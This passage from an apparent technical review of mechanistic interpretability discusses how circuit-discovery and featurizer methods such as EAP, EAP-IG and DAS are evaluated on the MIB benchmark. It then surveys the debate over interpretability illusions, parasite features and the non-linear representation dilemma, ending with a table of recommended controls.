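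They then repeated the measurement while holding some later components at their original values so they couldn't compensate. Averaged over many choices of which components to hold fixed, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. A method that scores components one at a time can therefore rank them in the wrong order, even in this well-studied circuit.

### Faithfulness and the two area scores

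MIB tests a circuit by patching every component and connection outside it with values from the counterfactual prompt. If the circuit does the work, the model should still prefer the original answer. Let m be the logit of the original prompt's right answer minus that of the counterfactual prompt's right answer. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m(N) comes from the intact model N, and m(∅) comes from a run with everything patched. Suppose m(N) is 4 and m(∅) is −4. A circuit with an m of 3.2 has a faithfulness of 7.2/8, or 0.9. If the circuit's m is 5.6, its faithfulness is 1.2, so it favours the right answer more strongly than the whole model does.

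A method usually gives every edge (a connection between two components) a score, and researchers can build a larger or smaller circuit from the same ranking. The 2025 shared task used nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges. MIB summarizes the results in two scores, where k is the share of edges in the circuit:

- Integrated circuit performance ratio: CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk
- Integrated circuit-model distance: CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

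Both integrals run from 0 to 1. A higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0. CPR is more suitable when the goal is to find components that help the model perform the task, while CMD is more suitable when the goal is to reproduce the model's behaviour, including its weaknesses.

For example, if faithfulness is 0.5 for circuits with fewer than half of the edges and 1.5 for larger ones, CPR is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, the same as for circuits that match the model at every size. But CMD is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, because it counts both the shortfall and the overshoot as errors.

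### Attribution patching with integrated gradients

Testing each edge with its own patch takes a separate run per edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one calculation of gradients. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

score = (u′ − u) · ∂m/∂v

Here u and u′ are the first component's outputs on the original and counterfactual prompts. The gradient ∂m/∂v is how quickly m changes as the input to v changes. Multiplying this gradient by the difference between the two outputs gives the change in m that the patch would cause if m changed at a constant rate.

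Transformers are not linear, so EAP's estimate can be wrong. Suppose m = min(x, 1), which rises with the input x until x reaches 1 and then stays level. The original prompt gives x = 3 and the counterfactual gives x = 0. The patch lowers m from 1 to 0, but the gradient at x = 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. In the example, the gradient is 1 for a third of the way from 0 to 3 and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3. The estimate is (0 − 3) × 1/3 = −1, which equals the true effect. One version of EAP-IG interpolates between the two prompts' token vectors, and another between their internal activations.

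These are some of the CMD scores that Arad and colleagues report:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | MCQA, Llama-3.1 | ARC (Challenge), Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP, patching with average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| EAP, patching with counterfactual values | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, token vectors | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
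| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

If faithfulness stayed at 0 until circuits contained half of the edges, then rose linearly to 1, CMD would be 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which is close to the random score.

On GPT-2's indirect-object task, EAP-IG and plain EAP with counterfactual values both score 0.03. Integrated gradients help much more in Qwen, but plain EAP does slightly better on the two Llama tasks in the table. Plain EAP seems less reliable for small circuits. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, the 69 circuits that EAP-IG selected with 5% of the edges had a median faithfulness of 0.90, and all scored above 0.3. Of the 59 that plain EAP selected, 17 scored below 0.3, and four did no better than a model with everything patched.

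On GPT-2's indirect-object task, the token-vector version of EAP-IG has a CPR of 1.85, far above the 1 expected of circuits that match the model. These can't be the same circuits that gave a CMD of 0.03, because CPR can differ from 1 by no more than CMD. The CPR circuits probably include the edges with the most positive scores, while the CMD circuits include those with the largest scores of either sign. Leaving out edges that work against the right answer raises CPR, but the circuit then no longer behaves like the model.

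### The 2025 shared task and later circuit methods

In 2025, the BlackboxNLP workshop held a competition based on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. They improved on the baselines mainly by combining several rankings or by filtering out unstable edges.

One team averaged the scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. It also used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. Averaging all four sets of scores raised CPR on GPT-2's indirect-object task to 2.43. The team's paper, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), describes this hybrid as the best method on both CPR and CMD.

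In the final results, however, a second team had slightly lower CMD than the hybrid on the indirect-object task (0.02 versus 0.03 in GPT-2, and 0.01 versus 0.02 in Qwen). This team recalculated the edge scores on many random samples of the training data and removed edges whose effect changed sign. It also fixed the proportion of edges with positive scores and chose the set of edges by integer programming instead of adding them one at a time.

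The filtering may make a circuit behave more like the whole model, but it doesn't always work. On multiple choice in Llama-3.1, the second team's CMD was 0.45, much worse than EAP's 0.09. A third method, which scored whole paths from the input to the output, had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.57 in Qwen on the same indirect-object task. Arad and colleagues found no overall winner. The hybrid had results for only three combinations of model and task, and the competition didn't compare how much computation the methods used.

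*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports MIB results for a method called RelP, which had the lowest CMD on three of five Llama-3.1 tasks and the second lowest on the other two. The comparison used scores from the original MIB paper, so it doesn't show how RelP would rank against the later competition entries.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their own method, JuntaLearner, with Matryoshka Attribution, another 2026 method. JuntaLearner learns which sets of components have a large effect when patched together. Across the twelve combinations, the average CMD was about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka Attribution. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, but its CMD was worse than that of random circuits because its circuits often overshoot. JuntaLearner did much worse than EAP-IG, whose average CMD is about 0.07. But JuntaLearner selected whole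 components, and MIB generally found that methods do better when they can select individual edges.

### What a faithful circuit leaves open

A low CMD shows that the selected circuits preserve the model's preference between two answers when the rest of the model processes the counterfactual prompt, but not that the circuits are small. CMD gives equal weight to every percentage point of circuit size, so a method could score about 0.03 even if none of its circuits with fewer than 3% of the edges worked at all.

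Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore also average faithfulness on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to small circuits and can reverse the ranking of methods. In one comparison on Qwen3-1.7B, a method that recovered nothing until its circuits reached 1% of the components had slightly better CPR and CMD than one that worked from the smallest sizes. On the logarithmic scale, it scored 0.59 and the other method scored 0.76.

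Faithful circuits can also contain different heads. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), three versions of EAP each selected 15 heads for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. All three circuits fully recovered the behaviour in a patching test, but they contained only 9 or 10 of 15 heads from the known circuit. When the experimenters set everything outside the circuits to zero, faithfulness was 0.88 and 0.70 for the two circuits with 9 known heads, and only 0.22 for the one with 10. Faithfulness depends heavily on how one removes the rest of the model, and agreement with the known heads doesn't guarantee a high score.

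MIB includes an InterpBench model trained to contain a known circuit, so methods can be checked against a definite answer. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a random edge from this circuit above a random edge outside it. The activation version of EAP-IG scored highest, at 0.81. Plain EAP with average values scored 0.78 and the token-vector version of EAP-IG scored 0.71, although EAP-IG usually has the better CMD in ordinary models.

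*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) tests whether the more faithful of two circuits is also the better one, comparing circuits of the same size that the same method found for the same task. When circuits were judged against human-identified reference circuits, the worse one had the higher faithfulness score in 15.9% of EAP pairs and 24.4% of EAP-IG pairs. The rate for EAP-IG was only 2.5% in InterpBench models, whose circuits are known exactly. Some of the apparent errors in ordinary models could come from mistakes in the human-identified circuits.

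A circuit may also consist of components that the model uses for many tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the heads that each method ranked highest for one task, and compared the damage to that task with the average damage to the others. Their five tasks included subject-verb agreement, addition and the seven-box task that Prakash and colleagues studied. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads that EAP-IG ranked highest usually disrupted the intended task about as much as removing those that the best methods ranked highest. But on three of the five tasks, the average damage to the other tasks was greater. Researchers can't detect this from faithfulness, because they measure it only on the task for which they selected the circuit.

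### An ordering variable and an answer variable

The variable track starts with a causal model, a short description of the steps that lead to the answer. For multiple choice, the causal model has two variables:

- The ordering variable is the position of the right option in the list.
- The answer variable is the letter at that position.

The ordering variable resembles the ordering IDs in entity binding because it refers to an option by its place in the list rather than its content. A method has to find the part of an activation that carries one of these variables. An interchange intervention tests this, using a counterfactual prompt whose options have different letters.

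Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, give an example. The original prompt says that coconuts are brown and asks for their colour, with options labelled X, C, P and A. "Brown" is second, so the answer is "C". The counterfactual prompt has options labelled K, B, Q and D, and its right answer is the fourth, "D". An experimenter copies part of an activation from the counterfactual run into the original run:

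| What the copied part carries | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|
| The ordering variable (fourth) | A |
| The answer variable ("D") | D |
| Nothing that the model uses | C |

If both prompts labelled their options A to D in the usual order, the fourth option would be "D" in both. The first two rows would then contain the same predicted letter, and the experiment couldn't distinguish the variables.

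The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the model gives the answer that the causal model predicts. For each layer, MIB takes the best of a few token positions. It then reports the average over layers, followed by the best layer in brackets. These are the results for ARC (Easy), in percent, including a method that Muratore and Mathis introduced:

| Method | Ordering, Gemma-2 | Answer, Gemma-2 | Ordering, Llama-3.1 |
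|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 88 (94) | 74 (84) |
| Masked neurons | 63 (80) | 82 (99) | 69 (82) |
| Masked principal components | 64 (81) | 78 (98) | 72 (83) |
| Masked autoencoder features | 54 (70) | 70 (89) | 55 (67) |
| Whole vector | 43 (74) | 63 (100) | 47 (72) |
| Random directions | 33 (33) | 18 (27) | 33 (33) |
| Muratore and Mathis | 71 (89) | 95 (98) | 80 (92) |

The ordering variable is a better test of a method than the answer variable. For the answer variable, copying the whole vector scores 100% at the best layer, because the vector at the last token already contains the answer by the late layers. Random directions score 33% for the ordering variable, probably because the predicted answer matches the original for about a third of the prompt pairs.

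DAS does best among the original methods, as it did on RAVEL. The autoencoder features score about ten points below ordinary neurons, although a trained mask selected what to copy in both cases. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes another unsupervised method, which divides the activation space into regions with their own directions. On MIB's multiple-choice task, this method scored up to 15 points higher than autoencoders and nearly matched masked neurons in Gemma-2.

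### Newer featurizers

Only one team entered the variable track of the 2025 shared task. It extended DAS with nonlinear functions. One version passed the features through a tanh function during training, and the other also used a small MLP. In Llama-3.1, the results were:

| Variable | DAS | With tanh | With an MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's country (RAVEL) | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| City's continent (RAVEL) | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
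| City's language (RAVEL) | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Ordering (MCQA) | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Carried digit (arithmetic) | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

The gains were large for stored facts, small for the ordering variable, and absent for arithmetic. The MLP improved very little on the simpler version. Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible featurizer may learn to compute a variable that the model doesn't use.

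*PLOT* (2026) reduces the computation DAS needs. It first uses a gradient-free search to narrow down where a variable is likely to be, then applies DAS only there.

Muratore and Mathis kept the linear directions of DAS but changed the training. They paired prompts at random and took the target from the language model itself, instead of using selected pairs with the causal model's answers. If the language model gives the fourth option of the second prompt a probability of 0.8, the patched model should give the fourth option of the first prompt the same probability.

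Their method usually matched or exceeded DAS at the best layer on the multiple-choice, ARC and arithmetic tasks, but it scored lower on RAVEL. Much of the advantage came from more training data and updates. When they gave both methods the same amount of each, the two performed about equally. The carefully chosen pairs therefore seem to matter less than one might expect. In one test on Gemma-2, shuffling the pairs lowered accuracy by only 0.07 to 1.34 percentage points.

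They also found that MIB can give a higher score to directions that capture the task's right answers than to directions that capture the model's own computation. They trained one set of directions on the right answers to ARC questions and another on Gemma-2's own probabilities. On MIB's test, which uses only questions that the model answers correctly, the first set scored 71.5% and the second 70.0%. They then copied activations from 111 questions that the model had answered wrongly, and checked whether this also transferred the wrong answer. It did in 72.1% of cases with the first set and 85.9% with the second, so the second set better captured what the model had computed.

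A high score also applies only to the kinds of prompts tested. Muratore and Mathis learned directions for the ordering variable from options labeled with capital letters, then tested them on other labels. With lowercase letters, the patched model gave the predicted answer every time. Copying from a prompt with digits into one with capital letters worked in 92% to 96% of cases, so the directions encode a position that doesn't depend on the label. But copying into a prompt with digits worked in only 45% to 49% of cases, although Gemma-2 answered 95% of the digit questions correctly. With digits, the model must also be using information outside those directions to choose its answer.

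## What interventions can fail to show

A high interchange intervention accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model normally computes its answers the way a hypothesis describes. The patch may activate a route the model doesn't use in ordinary runs, or a flexible featurizer may itself compute the variable. A rival hypothesis may also predict the same answers.

### Combining two unrelated directions

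Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a patch along a learned direction can change the answer by combining two other directions:

- A disconnected direction varies with the input, but nothing later in the model responds to it.
- A dormant direction can change the output, but it normally has the same value for every input.

Suppose an activation has two entries, and later layers use only the second. A positive second entry pushes the output towards "Rome", and a negative one pushes it towards "Paris". The activation is (−1, 0) for "The Eiffel Tower is in" and (1, 0) for "The Colosseum is in". The first entry is disconnected because later layers ignore it, and the second is dormant because it is 0 for both prompts.

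Now let the learned direction be v = (1, 1)/√2. The values along v are −1/√2 for the Eiffel Tower and 1/√2 for the Colosseum, a difference of √2. Patching from the Colosseum into the Eiffel Tower prompt therefore adds √2 · v = (1, 1):

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

| What the patch replaces | Activation after the patch | Value that later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| First entry | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second entry | (−1, 0) | 0 |
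| Whole vector | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Value along v | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the patch along v favours "Rome", and it does so with an activation that neither prompt produces.

Many such combinations exist among the neurons inside an MLP layer. In GPT-2 small, each of these layers has 3,072 neurons, and its second matrix maps their activations to a vector with 768 entries. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations therefore have no effect on the layer's output. DAS trains a direction using only the answers that patching along it produces, so the direction can include these dimensions.

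### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find directions in GPT-2 XL's MLP layers along which patching changed one recalled fact into another. One patch, for example, made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". But two checks showed that this result was misleading. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction, and replacing the layer's whole activation hardly changed the logit difference between the two cities.

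They ran the same checks on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, looking for the direction that encodes which name comes first. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Patch at layer 8 | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
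| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, and the one in the MLP layer fails both. Every direction in the residual stream matters to at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the residual stream direction that the name mover heads don't read.

They also repeated the MLP experiment after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Nothing the layer had learned can explain this result. They argue that such directions probably exist in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

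### Why an edit can work in almost any layer

A patch along one direction has nearly the same form as a ROME edit, which adds a rank-one matrix abᵀ to an MLP layer's second matrix W. For neuron activations x, the edit adds (b · x)a to the layer's output. Patching x along v with the value from another activation x′ adds (v · x′ − v · x)Wv to the output. In both cases, the added vector lies along a fixed line, that of a for the edit and Wv for the patch, and only its size and sign depend on x.

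To match the edits more closely, Makelov and colleagues let v have any length and set the value from the other prompt to zero. The patch then changes the layer's output exactly as replacing W with W − (Wv)vᵀ would. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they found patches of this kind that closely matched ROME's edits. When they removed the disconnected part of v, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

Conversely, for any patch along one direction between two prompts, some rank-one edit changes the layer's output at that token by the same amount. Using the edit instead of the patch barely changed the model's predictions.

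This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in layers where tracing finds little effect. A rank-one edit needs neuron activations that distinguish the subject and a matrix that can produce the required output. A layer can meet both conditions without storing the fact. An edit is meant to change the model, so it can legitimately use a dormant route. Makelov and colleagues compared the patches and edits only by rewrite score and by how much they disturbed the layer's output, so the match may not extend to reworded prompts or related facts.

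### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Different inputs naturally produce different values along directions that later components ignore, so a direction that the model uses can have a large disconnected part.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a small network from the original paper. It turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second entry plus the third, which equals x. The third entry carries the input, and patching it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 correctly gives 5. But when they removed the disconnected part of this direction, the output was only 1.8, so a direction that both sides accept seems to fail the check.

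The output drops because the remaining vector is shorter. Rescaling the vector to length 1, as a patch along its direction requires, brings the output back to 5. The same happens with the combination of the first two entries that Makelov and colleagues call illusory, because this network's output depends on only one direction. The example therefore can't show whether the check works in larger networks.

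Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about the indirect-object result. The patch in the MLP layer made the model predict the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components supply the position signal, so one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself. Even so, a researcher who required high interchange intervention accuracy would have rejected this direction.

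The factual recall experiment has a more basic flaw. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. According to Wu and colleagues, this test can support only the dummy hypothesis that the patch always returns the other prompt's answer. Many directions could pass such a test, but few would work for new landmarks.

This criticism is right, and it means the Eiffel Tower case doesn't show that a properly trained DAS direction would be misleading. The criticism doesn't apply to the indirect-object case, where the test prompts had new names, objects, places and sentence templates. In that case, the best evidence is the patch of the whole MLP activation, together with the test using random weights. Patching the whole activation could also fail because two parts of it cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues think such exact cancellation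 is unlikely to be common.

The two groups agree on where to apply DAS. Makelov and colleagues recommend the residual stream, which RAVEL uses, and Wu and colleagues also found a strong direction for name position there, with an accuracy of about 70%, and almost nothing in the MLP layer.

### False variables in the residual stream

Working in the residual stream doesn't remove the risk. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) links pairs of directions, one that distinguishes two groups of inputs and one that steers the output. These directions need not be disconnected or dormant, and the model may use both for unrelated purposes.

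Their featurizer was slightly more flexible than DAS because, after rotating the activation, it applied a further linear map to two of the new coordinates. In Pythia-1B, they trained it to make the subject's gender control whether the verb is singular or plural. Under this rule, inserting the value from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" should favour "are" over "is". The patches had a strong effect in this direction, although no competent model of English follows such a rule.

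The other case is the carried digit from MIB's arithmetic task, which a researcher might reasonably expect to find. For "The sum of 27 and 64 is", removing the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. The new featurizer could make this change in Llama-3.1-8B, where ordinary DAS had performed poorly. But when Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions it used, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. They could also train the featurizer to use the carry to shift answers by amounts other than 10.

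Self-repair could hide some of the damage from the deletion, and the model may represent the carry elsewhere or in a non-linear form. The results show only that these two dimensions can control the answer without being necessary for addition.

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create such links whenever the inputs form well-separated groups and a steering direction exists. Under stricter conditions, a rotation can create them too, so in principle DAS, which learns a rotation, can also do so.

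### When any network matches any algorithm

Non-linear featurizers make the problem much worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, some featurizer makes every interchange intervention give the answer that the algorithm predicts. The theorem requires that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
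- every layer gives each input a different activation;
- every layer has activations that lead to each possible output;
- the network is large enough for its neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order.

The middle two conditions explain why this is possible. If each input has its own activation, the activation identifies the input, and a sufficiently flexible function can compute what the algorithm would do. If every output has some activation that leads to it, the function can then return one that produces the predicted answer. The network doesn't have to compute any of the algorithm's intermediate steps.

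The proof doesn't establish whether training can find such a function, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments. In one task, a small network was given two pairs of objects and had to decide whether the objects matched in both pairs or differed in both. With the most flexible featurizer, interchange intervention accuracy was over 80% even when the network's weights were random, though guessing would be right about half the time because the answer is yes or no.

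On the indirect-object task, accuracy reached nearly 100% in Pythia language models with random weights, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learned the task even when fully trained. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so the proof doesn't cover these results.

Flexible featurizers can also hide differences between layers. In the task with pairs of objects, a linear featurizer worked well in the early layers of the trained network and much worse in the third, while a non-linear one was nearly perfect in all three. An experimenter who used only the non-linear featurizer would have no evidence of where the network represents the variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the same point in formal terms, stating that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where a model represents each variable.

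Benchmarks that rank featurizers by interchange intervention accuracy can reward a featurizer for its own computation. The non-linear versions of DAS in the 2025 shared task, for example, may have scored higher partly for this reason. A private test set can't rule this out, but benchmarks could run each featurizer on an untrained copy of the model, where a high score can't come from anything the model learned.

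### Which featurizers to allow

Restricting featurizers to linear functions is the simplest solution. In Pythia-410M, the accuracy of a linear featurizer rose during training at roughly the same pace as the model's performance, while a large non-linear one was nearly perfect throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but they have no formal argument for preferring the linear result. Linear featurizers would also miss any variable that a model represents non-linearly.

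Researchers can also report accuracy together with the featurizer's complexity, as they have done with probes. This shows how much flexibility a result required, but it doesn't establish a limit on how much is acceptable.

Generalization is a more direct test. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing on the indirect-object task, the non-linear featurizer failed. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) base their response to the theorem on this kind of result. They accept that, in a minimal sense, every network implements every algorithm if any featurizer is allowed. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the model does with new inputs or after further training. If a model compares shapes by a general rule for sameness, the same variable should still work when arrows replace the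 shapes.

This shifts the question from whether a featurizer exists to whether it is useful, which experimenters can measure. Geiger and colleagues add that nobody had yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, so the linear restriction may exclude little in practice. But generalization can't settle every case, because the false variables in Pythia-1B and Llama-3.1-8B also worked on held-out prompts.

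### Rival hypotheses and the choice of prompts

Patching misses whatever the two prompts have in common, such as the continent when both landmarks are in Europe. Even the differences that it does detect may fit several hypotheses. If a patch from the Colosseum prompt changes "Paris" to "Rome", the patched part might carry the location, the landmark's whole identity, or just a push towards the word "Rome". Asking other questions about the Eiffel Tower, with the same patch, would separate them:

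| What the patched part carries | City | Country | Main material |
|---|---|---|---|
| A push towards "Rome" | Rome | Rome | Rome |
| The location | Rome | Italy | iron |
| The landmark's identity | Rome | Italy | stone |

All three hypotheses would score 100% on a test with questions only about cities. Adding more landmarks would rule out a fixed push towards "Rome", but the other two would still make the same predictions, so the experimenter has to add a question for which their predictions differ. Studies of binding had a similar gap. A purely positional account fitted short lists and failed only when researchers tested it on longer lists and compared it with rival mechanisms.

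### Controls to look for

| Control | Result that should raise doubts |
|---|---|
| Random directions | They score nearly as well as the learned ones |
| Held-out entities | Accuracy falls sharply on names or landmarks that weren't in the training data |
| Untrained models | The featurizer still scores highly when the model's weights are random |
| Full-vector patches | Replacing part of an activation changes the answer, but replacing all of it doesn't |
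| Rival causal models | Another hypothesis predicts the same answers on every test prompt |

A random subspace should have the same number of dimensions as the learned one, and its score may be well above zero, as it was for MIB's ordering variable.

If patching the full vector scores as highly as patching with the featurizer, the test can be passed without separating the variable from anything else, so the featurizer's score doesn't show that it has isolated the variable.
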